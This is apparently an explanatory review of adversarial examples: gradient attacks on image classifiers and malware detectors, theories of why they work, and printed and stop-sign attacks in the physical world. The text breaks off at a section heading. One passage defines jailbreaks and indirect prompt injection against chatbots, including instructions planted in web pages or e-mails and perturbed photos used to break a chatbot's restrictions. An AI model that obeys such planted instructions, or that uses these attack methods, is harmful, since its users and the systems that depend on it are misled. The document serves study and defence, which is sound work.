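# Adversarial attacks on images and speech, and how attacks on text differ

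## What an adversarial example is

An adversarial example is an input that somebody has altered on purpose so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong while a person would still give the original answer. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) describes a 3D-printed turtle that still looks like a turtle to a person, but that an image classifier labelled a rifle from most angles.

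*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, traces adversarial examples through the spam filters that researchers fooled in 2004 to the work of Christian Szegedy and colleagues, who fooled neural networks for images in 2013 and coined the term.

Definitions of an adversarial example vary in strictness. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) counts any input that an attacker designed to cause a mistake, whether or not it resembles anything. *Adversarial Examples in Modern Machine Learning*, a review by Wiyatno, Xu and colleagues (2019), also requires the input to resemble a valid one to a human. The narrower definition suits most of the well-known cases in images, speech and text, which start from an ordinary photograph, recording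 or sentence with a known right answer. Under both definitions, the attack comes after training. Putting bad data into the training set is a different kind of attack, called poisoning.

### Scores and gradients

A classifier takes in a list of numbers and outputs a score for each possible class, such as "turtle", "rifle" or "espresso". The scores usually lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1, so people read them as probabilities. The label is the class with the highest score. The classifier therefore always outputs a label, even for an input unlike anything in the training data.

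The model computes the scores from the input using its parameters, which are numbers adjusted during training. To train the model, a program runs labelled examples through it and computes a loss for each, a number that is large when the right class got a low score. The program then computes a gradient, which gives the direction to change each parameter to reduce the loss.

The gradient of an image's score is a list of slopes, one for each pixel. In an invented image of three pixels, the gradient of the "rifle" score might be +0.02, −0.01 and +0.005. Brightening the first pixel by one step would then raise the score by about 0.02, brightening the second would lower it by about 0.01, and brightening the third would raise it by about 0.005. Brightening the first and third pixels and darkening the second would therefore raise the score.

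Training adjusts a model's parameters while the examples stay fixed. An attacker keeps the parameters fixed and changes the input, using the gradient of the score with respect to that input. Backpropagation computes both this gradient and the one used in training, so anyone with a copy of the model already has most of what the attack requires. Wiyatno and colleagues describe the simplest version as "undoing training", because the attacker raises the loss that training lowered. An attacker who wants a particular wrong answer instead lowers the loss for a false pair, such as a picture of a turtle with the label "rifle".

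Searching for an adversarial example in a well-trained model would be nearly hopeless without a gradient or some substitute for it. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a system that fails once in a billion random trials. A tester who tries a million random inputs has just under a 0.1% chance of seeing it fail even once, whereas an attacker looks for the failure directly.

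### The attacker's problem

Most attacks on images and speech are attempts to solve one problem, which Athalye and colleagues state in roughly this form before they adapt it to solid objects:

> maximise log P(t | x′) over all x′ such that d(x, x′) ≤ ε

Here x is the original input and x′ is the altered one. P(t | x′) is the model's score for t, the wrong answer the attacker wants. The logarithm makes the numbers easier to handle and does not change which x′ is best. The perturbation is the difference between x′ and x. The function d measures the distance between the two inputs, and ε, the perturbation budget, is the largest distance the attacker may use. The altered input must also be valid, with every pixel inside the range that an image file can hold.

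Two distances are common. Suppose the three pixels have brightnesses 100, 150 and 200 on the usual scale from 0 to 255, and an attacker changes them to 103, 147 and 203. The maximum-change distance is the largest change to any single pixel, here 3. The Euclidean distance is the square root of the sum of the squared changes, here √(9 + 9 + 9), or about 5.2. If another attacker changes only the first pixel, from 100 to 105, both distances are 5.

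With the slopes above, both attackers raise the "rifle" score by about 0.1. Which of them made the smaller change depends on the ruler. A maximum-change budget of 4 admits only the attacker who touched all three pixels, and a Euclidean budget of 5.1 admits only the one who touched a single pixel. A budget therefore means nothing until its distance is stated. (Researchers write the maximum-change distance as ℓ∞ and the Euclidean one as ℓ2. There is also ℓ0, which just counts how many values changed.)

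The gradient is accurate only near the point where it was computed, so one large step along it can fail to find an adversarial example. The standard remedy is projected gradient descent, which repeatedly takes a small step, moves the result back within the budget if it went outside, and computes a new gradient. For example, if the first pixel started at 100 and no pixel may change by more than 3, a value of 104 is reset to 103 before the next step.

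Some authors instead define the problem as finding the smallest distance at which the label changes, as Belinkov and Glass (2018) do in *Analysis Methods in Neural Language Processing*. The fixed-budget version gives the share of inputs that fail within the budget, while the smallest-distance version gives an average distance to failure. Researchers usually can't compute the exact optimum in either version, as Carlini and colleagues stress, so a failed attack may only mean that the attacker searched badly.

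### Pixels, sound samples and tokens

All of this assumes an input that can change by a small amount. A digital image is a grid of pixels, and each pixel in a colour image usually has three brightness values, for red, green and blue. These values are whole numbers, but one step out of 255 is so small that attackers treat the scale as continuous and round at the end. A sound recording is a sequence of numbers giving the height of the sound wave, measured thousands of times a second, and each of these samples can also change slightly.

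Text reaches a model differently from images and speech. Software first cuts the text into tokens, each a word or a piece of a word, and replaces each token with its number in a fixed list. The model uses that number to look up the token's embedding in a table. An embedding is a long vector of continuous numbers, and all later computation works on embeddings.

Tokens with consecutive numbers need not have similar meanings. If "dull" is number 4,310, then number 4,311 might be "Denmark". An attacker can replace "dull" with another token or leave it alone, but cannot change it by one per cent. Belinkov and Glass point out that this complicates both halves of the general problem, because the distance between two sentences has no obvious definition and a gradient with respect to a discrete input does not exist. The embeddings do have gradients, but a slightly changed embedding will generally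 match no row in the table, so no word a person could type would produce it.

Multimodal language models, which accept images or sound as well as text, also turn patches of a picture and stretches of a recording into embeddings. They usually compute these embeddings from the pixel or sample values instead of looking them up, so a slight change to the picture changes the embedding slightly.

### Kinds of attack

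A targeted attack must produce one chosen wrong output, while an untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong output. ImageNet, an image collection used to train many classifiers, has separate classes for Siberian huskies and Alaskan malamutes, and Wiyatno and colleagues note that an untargeted attack may succeed just by confusing the two. Making a classifier label a dog as an aeroplane is harder and would matter more.

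Attackers also differ in how much they know about the model. A white-box attacker can read the model's parameters and so compute its gradients. A black-box attacker can only send inputs and look at outputs. Some attackers fall in between, such as one who knows the model's design but not its parameters. If the model returns scores, a black-box attacker can estimate the gradients by changing the input slightly and seeing how the scores change. If it returns only a label, the attacker can search along the boundary where the label changes. According to Vassilev and colleagues, recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries. A black-box attacker can also use transfer, which means building the attack on their own model and then trying it on the target, where it often works too.

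Most published tests are white-box. *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives* (2025) gives the usual reason, that full access allows the strongest attacks and so the most accurate measure of a model's robustness. Carlini and colleagues also cite Kerckhoffs' principle, a rule from cryptography that a defender should assume the design will leak. A model that withstands white-box attackers will withstand black-box ones, but the reverse does not follow. A successful white-box attack shows that a weakness exists, but not whether an outsider could have found it.

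People confuse two terms used about chatbots, "jailbreak" and "prompt injection", with adversarial examples and with each other. Vassilev and colleagues define a jailbreak as a user's attempt to get round the restrictions on a model's output, such as its refusal to help with something harmful. Prompt injection exploits the way an application joins trusted instructions and untrusted material into one text. In its indirect form, a third party plants instructions in a web page, an e-mail or other material that the model processes for its user, who is the victim rather than the attacker. Vassilev and colleagues also recognise a direct form, which the user types, but the term "prompt injection" is more useful if it is kept for the indirect form. The software developer Simon Willison (2024) complained that he kept seeing people write "prompt injection" when they meant jailbreaking.

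Neither term implies that a person would miss the attack, or that it started from an input with a right answer. A jailbreak can be a page of obvious gibberish. A jailbreak can also be built like an adversarial example. An attacker might use gradients to compute a faint perturbation of a photograph, then show the result to a chatbot to break its restrictions.

### Four questions for every case

Security researchers describe an attack by its threat model, a statement of the attacker's goals, knowledge and capabilities. Results in this field are hard to compare without a threat model, and four questions cover most of what one should contain.

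Attacks differ in how much of the input the attacker controls. Many papers assume, often without saying so, that the attacker sets every pixel value directly. Someone who can only put a sticker on a sign controls much less, because the pixel values also depend on the camera, the lighting and the viewing angle. It also matters whether the attacker chose the starting photograph or had to use a given one.

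Attacks differ in how much the attacker knows about the target. The attacker may know everything about it, have only a limited number of queries, or know nothing about it. Attacks also differ in computing effort, which matters because an attack that takes days per input threatens different systems from one that takes seconds.

Gilmer and colleagues set out five grades of what must stay the same for a person, from strictest to loosest. The first requires that nobody be able to tell the altered input from the original. The second requires only that the content be preserved. For example, someone who illegally streams a boxing match can crop the picture heavily to get past a copyright filter, because the viewers only want to see the fight. The third requires only that the input look or sound unsuspicious, as a voicemail might even if it carries a hidden command for a voice assistant. The fourth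 requires only that the input contain certain content, such as any cat at all, or a piece of malware that still runs. The fifth allows any input.

Gilmer and colleagues argue that papers on defences had mostly studied "toy games" of small perturbations with no specific security concern behind them. Carlini and colleagues concede that small perturbation budgets match real threats poorly, but defend their use because a model that fails under a small budget will almost certainly fail against a less restricted attacker. They add that passing the test doesn't guarantee the model will withstand that attacker. Ian Goodfellow co-wrote both papers, and their positions are compatible, because small budgets can be a reasonable way to find weak models without being a good way to certify safe ones.

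Success is usually measured by the attack success rate, the share of attempts that reach the attacker's goal. This rate depends considerably on how attempts are counted. If the model gives a wrong answer other than the attacker's target, a targeted attack has failed, but an untargeted one has succeeded. Some papers count only originals that the model had labelled correctly, while others accept any change of label. Researchers also need to check that people still give the original answer, because a distance below ε measures only the change in pixels.

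## The panda labelled a gibbon

### Malware files and a handwritten 3

One of the earliest gradient attacks targeted malware detectors, with pictures used only to illustrate it. *Evasion attacks against machine learning at test time* (Biggio, Corona and colleagues, 2017; first presented in 2013) studied classifiers that give each file a single number, positive for "malicious" and negative for "legitimate". The attacker starts from a malicious file and follows the gradient to lower the number. With a set limit on the distance from the original, this is projected gradient descent, though the name came into use for image attacks only later.

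The files were PDFs, and the classifiers used counts of about 100 keywords in each one. Deleting part of a PDF tends to corrupt it, while adding to it is easy, so the attacker could only raise the counts. The file had to keep working as malware, but its appearance didn't matter. The researchers set each classifier's threshold so that it wrongly flagged 0.5% of legitimate files. A linear classifier, which multiplies each count by a fixed weight and adds the results, missed almost every malicious file once the attacker had added 5 to 10 keywords. An attacker who knew only the keyword list and the type of classifier did nearly as well by training a copy on 100 files labelled by the target classifier and attacking the copy.

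Neural networks seemed much more resistant because their output was almost flat around most malicious files, so the gradient was close to zero and the search stalled after a few steps. When Biggio and colleagues added a term that pulled each file towards known legitimate ones, the attack worked far better on neural networks too. *Wild Patterns* (2017), a ten-year history of the field, adds that attackers can target even models without usable gradients, such as decision trees, by developing the attack on a copy that has them.

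The example was a handwritten "3", altered until a linear classifier labelled it a "7". The attacker could change the 784 pixels by up to 5,000 grey levels in total; nobody had yet required the change to be too small to see. The altered digit hardly resembled a 7 without the extra term, but with it the digit looked like a mixture of a 3 and a 7, so a person might hesitate over the answer.

### Photographs classified as ostriches

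Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, did ask for one. A network that recognises objects well ought to ignore tiny changes to a picture, since tiny changes don't turn one object into another. To test this, they looked for the smallest perturbation r that would produce a chosen wrong label:

> minimise ‖r‖₂ such that f(x + r) = l and x + r ∈ [0, 1]ᵐ

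Here f(x + r) is the label the network gives the altered image, l is the label the attacker wants, and the last condition keeps all m pixel values in the valid range. Nobody can solve this problem exactly for a large neural network, so Szegedy and colleagues instead minimised c times the size of the perturbation plus the loss for the label l, where c is a constant. Raising c favours a smaller change over reaching the label, so they tried a range of values. They used L-BFGS, a general-purpose gradient-based optimiser.

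"Intriguing properties of neural networks" (2013) describes attacks on several small classifiers of handwritten digits, the ImageNet classifier AlexNet, and a network of about a billion parameters trained on some ten million YouTube images. For every network and image tested, the attacks produced an adversarial example that was hard to tell from the original. AlexNet labelled all the altered photographs in the paper's figure "ostrich". Over 64 examples, the average distortion was 0.0065 on a scale from 0 to 1, or less than two of the 255 steps in pixel brightness.

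Random noise was much less effective than perturbations chosen by the optimiser. The researchers added so much noise to one set of digits that a person could hardly read them, and the network still got about half of them right. The optimiser's perturbations were roughly a sixteenth of that size and brought the network's accuracy to zero.

The attacks also transferred between networks. Szegedy and colleagues split 60,000 training digits into two halves and trained networks of the same design on each. Perturbations built for the first network caused the second to misclassify 5.9% of digits, against 2.4% for random noise of the same size. When they enlarged the perturbations by more than half, the error rate rose to 43%, against 2.7% for equally large noise. A network of a different design that shared the first one's training data failed on 26.2% of the original perturbations and 98% of the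 enlarged ones. An attacker without access to a model might therefore fool it, especially with similar training data and larger perturbations.

Szegedy and colleagues tentatively suggested that adversarial examples sit in tiny "pockets" of the space of possible images. The pockets would be so improbable that ordinary testing never hits one, but so densely scattered that one lies close to almost every picture, much as there is a fraction close to every number.

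### One step along the signs

A year later Szegedy co-wrote a paper that rejected the pockets. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, replaced the long optimisation with a single step, which they called the fast gradient sign method:

> x′ = x + ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y))

J is the training loss, θ the model's parameters, y the correct label, and ∇ₓ J the gradient of the loss with respect to the image. The sign function reduces each component of the gradient to its direction, +1 or −1, so every pixel value moves by exactly ε, up where that raises the loss and down where it doesn't. The attacker who turned pixels of 100, 150 and 200 into 103, 147 and 203 was following the same rule with a budget of 3.

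The method can discard the sizes of the gradient's components because the limit on change applies to each pixel separately, and an attacker gains nothing by changing a pixel less than the limit allows. For a linear model, no other perturbation within the limit does more damage. The method needs just one backpropagation pass per image.

The formula describes an untargeted attack. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) also gives a targeted version, which subtracts the sign of the gradient of the loss for the label the attacker wants.

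GoogLeNet, an ImageNet classifier, labelled the original photograph "panda" with 57.7% confidence. Goodfellow and colleagues altered the photograph with a single gradient-sign step of size ε = 0.007, and the network labelled the result "gibbon" with 99.3% confidence. On GoogLeNet's internal scale, 0.007 corresponds to one level out of 255, the smallest change that an ordinary image file can record. The attacker had the network's parameters and set every pixel value directly, so the experiment did not test whether the attack would still work after the picture was printed and photographed again.

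The error rates in the paper come from smaller images and larger perturbation budgets than the panda example. MNIST contains handwritten digits, CIFAR-10 contains small colour photographs in ten classes, and maxout is a type of neural network.

| Images | Model | Budget ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence in the wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | Linear classifier | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
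| MNIST | Maxout network | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| CIFAR-10 | Convolutional maxout network | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

A budget of 0.25 is a quarter of the range from black to white, a change anyone can see. Goodfellow and colleagues defend it by noting that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank paper, and that people read the altered digits without difficulty. That is a fair defence for digits, but the famous picture shows an invisible change to one photograph, while the famous percentages cover whole test sets with mostly visible changes.

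*Threat of Adversarial Attacks on Deep Learning in Computer Vision* (2018) reports that Kurakin and colleagues later tested the same method on the large photographs in ImageNet and measured error rates of about 63% to 69% for perturbation budgets from 2 to 32. The sixteenfold increase in budget made little difference, which suggests that a single step soon stops making good use of a larger budget.

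### How small changes add up

Goodfellow and colleagues thought that neural networks have this weakness because they behave too linearly, whereas earlier researchers had blamed the networks' complicated, non-linear shape. A plain linear classifier has the same weakness, and simple arithmetic shows why.

A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels contains 150,528 values. A linear classifier multiplies each value by a weight and adds up the products to get a raw score, which it then converts into a probability. Suppose the weights have an average size of 0.01, some positive and some negative. An attacker changes every value by 0.007, upwards where the weight is positive and downwards where it is negative. Each change adds 0.007 × 0.01 = 0.00007 to the score on average, so all 150,528 changes together raise it by about 10.5.

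The classifier uses the exponential function to convert scores to probabilities, so a gain of 10.5 relative to another class multiplies the odds by e^10.5, or about 36,000. A class that started at odds of 1 to 1,000 against the correct class would end at odds of about 36 to 1.

Random noise of the same size has almost no effect, because about half of the changes raise the score and half lower it. They mostly cancel, typically leaving a net change of 0.00007 × √150,528, or about 0.03. The attacker's perturbation is nearly 400 times as effective as equally faint noise. In an image of only three values, the attacker's gain would have been about 0.0002.

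In general, the score changes by ε × m × n, where m is the average size of a weight and n is the number of inputs. The effect grows with n, while the maximum-change distance stays at ε. This assumes that the weights stay about the same size as images get larger, though a model could in principle learn smaller ones.

Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a neural network, though not a linear classifier, behaves enough like one for the same attack to work. Designers choose components that respond almost linearly because they make networks easier to train. When the researchers changed an image of a digit by increasing amounts in the direction of the attack, the network's raw scores followed straight segments, and the wrong label persisted over a wide range of ε. This fits better with broad regions of error than with tiny pockets.

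Broad regions would also explain transfer. If networks trained for the same task end up with similar weights, a direction that fools one should fool the others. Goodfellow and colleagues built attacks on a maxout network and tested them on two simpler models. When a linear classifier and the maxout network both misclassified an image, they chose the same wrong digit 84.6% of the time. For a radial basis function network, which responds strongly only to inputs near a learned point, the figure was 54.3%. They concluded that linear behaviour accounts for a significant share of transfer, but not all of it.

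Results from the radial basis function network also supported the researchers' argument. The network misclassified 55.4% of attacked digits, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, which suggested that less linear models could avoid confident errors. However, it didn't generalise well, and the deeper versions the researchers tried were hard to train.

### Many steps, and better objectives

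An attacker with more computing time can replace the single step with projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, write the repeated version as:

> xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y)) )

Here t is the step number, α is the step size, L is the loss, and Π moves the result back within the budget. Each step is a small version of the fast gradient sign attack. The attack starts at a random point within the budget instead of at the original image, and a thorough attacker runs it several times from different points and keeps the best result.

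The advantage of taking several steps is clearest on networks that are hard to fool. Mądry and colleagues used adversarial training to harden a CIFAR-10 classifier, which then classified 87.3% of unaltered images correctly. When attacks could change each pixel value by up to 8 on a scale of 0 to 255, the one-step fast gradient sign method cut accuracy to 56.1%. Projected gradient descent cut it to 50.0% with 7 steps and 45.8% with 20. Testing only the one-step attack would therefore have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by about ten percentage points.

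Repeated attacks could still get stuck, since the loss has many separate peaks within the budget. Mądry and colleagues started the search from 100,000 random points around each of several images. The peaks they reached were far apart but all nearly equal in height. They therefore conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than projected gradient descent. They did not prove this, and acknowledged that higher, isolated peaks might exist.

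They also found careless measurement in an earlier paper, which claimed 70% accuracy against perturbations of up to 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1. An attacker who can change each pixel by more than 0.5 can turn every image the same uniform grey, which leaves nothing to classify, so the claimed accuracy could only reflect a weak attack.

Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, returned to the question of how small a perturbation can be. Like Szegedy and colleagues, they minimised a sum of two terms:

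> minimise ‖δ‖ + c · f(x + δ)

δ is the perturbation, and f measures how far the altered image is from receiving the target label t. They compared seven versions of f on MNIST. Three often failed to reach the hardest target class. The one they chose works on raw scores, which they write as Z:

> f(x′) = max( largest Z(x′)ᵢ for i ≠ t, minus Z(x′)ₜ ; −κ )

Suppose the raw scores are 9 for "panda" and 4 for "gibbon", the target. Then f is 5, and it falls to 0 when the two scores are equal. With κ = 0, the attacker gains nothing by raising "gibbon" further, so the optimiser can work on shrinking the perturbation. With κ = 3, it continues until "gibbon" leads by 3, which requires a larger change but gives a more confident error.

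The ordinary training loss works poorly for this trade-off. Its gradient is tiny around an image that the network classifies confidently, and much larger near the adversarial example. A value of c large enough to start the search is therefore far too large later on, when the optimiser moves quickly to the target label and the distance term has little effect. On MNIST, with randomly chosen targets, the attack using the training loss needed an average Euclidean change of 4.35, compared with 3.47 for the chosen f.

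Carlini and Wagner also found a new way to keep pixel values between 0 and 1. Clipping values to that range after each step can disturb an optimiser that keeps a running record of its past steps, so they wrote each pixel of the altered image as ½(tanh(w) + 1), which always lies in the range, and optimised w instead. Rounding to whole pixel values could spoil such small perturbations, so they searched for a nearby valid image when necessary. In one extreme case, they fooled Inception v3, another ImageNet classifier, by changing only the lowest bit of each pixel.

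Carlini and Wagner's attacks gave defences a much stricter test. Defensive distillation had cut the success rate of earlier attacks from 95% to 0.5%, but the new attacks produced adversarial examples for 100% of images on networks that used it. High-confidence examples built on an undefended network also fooled the defended one.

### Patterns that people do not see

Under the linear argument, adversarial examples are a defect in how models respond. In *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*, Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019) attribute them to the data. They argue that photographs contain patterns that people can't perceive but that do predict the label, and that a small perturbation can reverse these patterns. Training rewards only accuracy, so a model learns them along with visible features such as ears and tails.

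An invented example shows how a pattern can be both reliable and fragile. Suppose that photographs have 10,000 pixels, and that on a scale from 0 to 1 each pixel is on average 0.002 brighter than some midpoint in pictures of cats and 0.002 darker in pictures of dogs. Each pixel also varies at random, with a standard deviation of 0.1, so a single pixel is almost useless for telling cats from dogs. But the average over all 10,000 pixels has a standard deviation of only 0.001, so a classifier that answers "cat" whenever the average is above the midpoint is right about 98% of the time. If an attacker darkens every pixel of the cats and brightens every pixel of the dogs by 0.004, about one step on a 255-step brightness scale, the pictures look the same as before, but the classifier is wrong about 98% of the time.

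Ilyas and colleagues define a feature, roughly, as any function f that turns an image x into a number. They call it useful if y × f(x) is positive on average, where y is +1 for cats and −1 for dogs. They call it robust if that average stays positive after an attacker has applied the worst permitted perturbation to every image. If f is the average brightness minus the midpoint, y × f(x) averages 0.002 before the attack and −0.002 after it, so the feature is useful but not robust.

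To find out whether real photographs contain such features, they trained a network on images with labels that people would call wrong. They took a CIFAR-10 picture, say of a dog, chose another class at random, say "cat", and used projected gradient descent to perturb the picture until a standard classifier labelled it "cat". They limited the perturbation to a Euclidean distance of 0.5, which is a little over two steps out of 255 per value if spread evenly. They then stored the picture, which still looked like a dog, with the label "cat". After doing this to the whole training set, they trained a new network on it and tested the network on unaltered photographs with their correct labels.

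The new network scored 63.3%. It should have scored about 10%, the rate for guessing among ten classes, if the perturbations had been meaningless quirks of the first classifier. On a version of ImageNet with nine broad classes, the score was 87.9%. Networks trained on the correct data scored 95.3% and 96.6%, respectively.

In a harsher second version of the experiment, the researchers gave every picture of one class the label of the next class in the list, rather than a random false label. A network that learned only from what people see would have learned to make the same shift, and so would have got nearly every test photograph wrong. The new networks scored 43.7% on CIFAR-10 and 64.4% on the nine-class ImageNet, so they must have learned a good deal from the perturbations.

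The researchers also tried to remove the fragile patterns. They built a training set that kept mainly the features used by an adversarially trained model, then trained a network on it in the ordinary way. Under attacks that could change each image by a Euclidean distance of at most 0.25, this network classified 48.2% of CIFAR-10 images correctly, compared with 4.49% for a network trained on the original images. Both networks were trained the same way, which suggests that the training procedure alone does not explain the vulnerability.

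On this account, attacks transfer because networks trained on similar data pick up the same fragile patterns. Ilyas and colleagues trained five network designs on the mislabelled images. The original attacks transferred most often to the designs that learned most from these images.

### Where the explanations conflict

The linear argument and the feature account are partly compatible. The cat-and-dog classifier above is linear, and it fails because thousands of small changes add up. Linearity explains how an invisible perturbation can have a large effect, and the feature account explains why the weights point in the directions they do.

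Researchers disagree about whether linearity is the main cause of adversarial examples. Ilyas and colleagues object that some adversarial examples don't follow the linear pattern, and that less linear classifiers have not proved more robust. Mądry and colleagues had found perturbations that pointed partly against the gradient at the original image, and the match with the gradient got worse as the allowed perturbation size grew. In support of linearity, Carlini and Wagner found that the raw score of the target class rose almost linearly along the straight line from an original image to its adversarial version, with a correlation above 0.9. Linearity seems to describe ordinary networks' response to small perturbations well, and their response to larger ones less well.

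Other explanations account less well for the mislabelling experiment. Thomas Tanay and Lewis Griffin proposed that models overfit, which tilts the class boundary too close to the data. Overfitting to one training set wouldn't explain why a new network can learn from perturbations to classify fresh photographs. Other theorists showed that for some kinds of high-dimensional data every boundary passes close to most inputs, so no classifier can be robust. Yet researchers have trained reasonably robust classifiers on standard image collections, so this can't be the full explanation for real photographs. Ludwig Schmidt and colleagues argued that robust classification needs much more data than accurate classification. Ilyas and colleagues regard this as a consequence of their own view, because a model that must ignore the fragile patterns has less to learn from in each picture.

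Gabriel Goh criticised the experiment, pointing out that a perturbation aimed at "cat" might add a faint trace of a robust catlike pattern, and that the new network might learn from it. He measured this leakage and found that it could account for a small part of the accuracy in the version with random labels. It can't easily explain the accuracy in the version with shifted labels, where robust patterns point to the wrong class.

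*Adversarial Examples Are Not Real Features* (2023) asks whether the fragile patterns deserve to count as useful features. In the mislabelling experiment, the classifier that supplied the patterns and the one that learned from them were both trained on labelled pictures. The patterns' usefulness in this kind of training doesn't show that they are useful in general, as a tail or an ear presumably would be.

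Preetum Nakkiran challenged the claim by building adversarial examples that don't use such patterns. His perturbations fool the network they were built for but don't transfer to others, and a new network trained on the mislabelled images doesn't become a good classifier, so some adversarial examples are bugs. Ilyas and colleagues accept his result and claim only that fragile patterns are one source of the problem, and that it will persist as long as nothing in training steers models away from those patterns.

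## The 3D-printed turtle labelled a rifle

### Printed photographs and a phone camera

The attackers who got a network to label a photo of a panda as a gibbon set every pixel value themselves. Someone who attacks through a camera can't do this, because the printer, the light and the lens also affect the final values. A camera might lose a change as small as one step in 255.

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio (2016), in *Adversarial examples in the physical world*, tested whether such changes survive. They altered ImageNet photographs to fool the Inception v3 classifier, whose parameters they had, and printed the originals and altered versions on an office printer. They then photographed the pages with a hand-held phone in ordinary indoor light, pointing it roughly straight at the page and doing nothing to help the attacks survive. A program used QR codes in the corners of each page to find every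 picture, straighten it and crop it to its original square.

They compared three attacks. The first was the one-step fast gradient sign method. The second repeated that step many times, moving each pixel value by one level at a time. The third also took many steps, but aimed at whichever class the network considered least likely for the picture. With a budget of 16 levels out of 255 and 102 randomly chosen photographs for each attack, Inception v3 gave the correct label at these rates:

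| Attack | Altered image files | Photographs of altered prints | Photographs of unaltered prints |
|---|---|---|---|
| One step | 36.3% | 36.4% | 79.8% |
| Many steps | 28.4% | 49.0% | 72.9% |
| Many steps, least likely class | 1.0% | 60.0% | 71.1% |

Printing and photographing the pictures did not weaken the one-step attack. The attack that aimed for the least likely class was almost perfect on the files but lost most of its effect on paper. At a budget of 4, it had no real effect on the prints, since the classifier correctly labelled 75.8% of the altered ones and 76.8% of the unaltered ones.

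Kurakin and colleagues defined a destruction rate to separate the camera's effect from the classifier's ordinary mistakes. It is the share of successful attacks, on pictures the classifier had originally labelled correctly, that fail once the altered pictures are printed and photographed, so that the classifier labels them correctly again. The rate was 12.5% for the one-step attack, 40.4% for the many-step attack and 72.2% for the attack on the least likely class. The researchers attributed the higher rates to the subtler patterns that many-step attacks find, which depend on exact pixel values. Simulated distortions fitted this explanation. Changes in brightness and contrast undid fewer than 5% of the one-step and many-step attacks, while blur, noise or JPEG compression could undo 80% to 90% of the many-step ones.

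An attacker who can choose the picture should do better, so the researchers repeated the test using only pictures on which the attack had already fooled the classifier with at least 80% confidence. The one-step attack improved greatly, leaving only 5.1% of the photographed prints with the correct label. The many-step attacks became less effective, and the destruction rate for the least likely class rose to 87.5%.

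The researchers also held a few prints in front of a phone app that used a different model. The app mislabelled them, but the researchers gave no success rate. Wiyatno and colleagues point out that the prints seem to work only when they are directly in front of the camera and the lighting, distance and angle vary little.

### Stop signs seen from a moving car

Earlier work had found some evidence that a change of view could undo an attack. In *Foveation-based Mechanisms Alleviate Adversarial Examples* (2015), Luo, Boix and colleagues looked for the smallest perturbations that would push the right answer out of a network's five highest-scoring classes. On AlexNet, these perturbations cut the share of pictures with the right answer in the top five from 78.4% to 0.5%. Cropping each altered picture to the object and resizing it brought the share back to 78.0%.

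Luo and colleagues attributed this to the training photographs, which show objects at many sizes and positions. The network therefore learns to recognise a dog even when it is larger or further to the left, but it never learns to respond the same way to a perturbation that has moved or grown. After the crop, the network can still recognise the dog, but the perturbation no longer lines up with the weights that made it effective.

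The recovery from 0.5% to 78.0% makes cropping look stronger than it is. The researchers used the smallest perturbation they could find for each picture, so the pictures were only just misclassified and almost any change could restore the correct label. When they gave every picture a perturbation of the same barely visible size, cropping improved accuracy by 30 to 40 percentage points. The experiments were entirely digital, with no printing or photography. Luo and colleagues presented cropping as a defence and did not claim that practical systems were safe.

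Lu, Sibai and colleagues came much closer to that claim in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* (2017). A car approaching a stop sign photographs it repeatedly from different distances and angles. If an altered sign is misclassified only within a narrow range of distances, the car will still recognize a stop sign in most frames and can rely on the majority.

The researchers attacked YOLO, a detector. A classifier gives one label to a whole picture, while a detector also has to find the objects in a scene and draw a box around each. They altered images of stop signs, changing pixel values by up to 51 levels out of 255, which made the changes plainly visible. They then printed the signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which they considered equivalent to photographing a full-sized sign from a few metres away.

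At half a metre, YOLO detected 65% of the unaltered signs and 29% of those altered by a many-step gradient attack. At a metre and a half, it detected 28% and 27% respectively. The attack had almost no effect at that distance, but YOLO was already missing most of the unaltered signs, so there were few detections left for the attack to prevent.

Greater distance did not always help the detector. Lu and colleagues also built one-step attacks on a separate traffic-sign classifier and showed the printed signs to YOLO. These attacks cut detection from 67% to 47% at half a metre, and from 30% to 7% at a metre and a half. There were only 30 signs, so 7% means two signs, but the researchers had a plausible explanation. They said these perturbations had a coarser pattern, which a camera could still pick up from further away. Each perturbation seems to work best at a particular distance.

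For a more realistic test, the researchers fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with a camera on the windscreen. YOLO rarely misclassified the altered signs. In one run it labelled a sign a sports ball in two frames and recognised it in all the others, and the researchers attributed even those two mistakes to ordinary error. They tested the effect of angle only once, in the laboratory, where YOLO labelled an altered sign a toilet when the camera viewed it from one direction at about 20 centimetres.

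Lu and colleagues were more cautious in the paper than in its title. They acknowledged that their attack on YOLO was inefficient because it tried to change every number the detector produces, including the coordinates of the boxes. They also left open whether somebody could build an adversarial example that works under most viewing conditions. They wrote that the subject might become "a curiosity with little practical impact" only if nobody could build one.

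Quartz asked other researchers about the paper. Ian Goodfellow replied that the altered signs clearly did interfere with the detector, and Nicolas Papernot expected a more sophisticated attacker to design a pattern for several angles from the start. David Forsyth, one of the paper's authors, said the correct conclusion was "more research is needed".

Five days after the paper appeared, OpenAI published an attack of the kind that Papernot had described. Athalye (2017), in *Robust adversarial inputs*, first confirmed that ordinary attacks are fragile. Inception v3 labelled an altered picture of a cat "desktop computer", but enlarging the picture by a factor of 1.002 restored the label "tabby cat". He then produced a picture that kept its wrong label when he enlarged, shifted or rotated it. Lu and colleagues had been right about the existing attacks, which had not been designed to withstand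 a change of view.

### Optimising for many views at once

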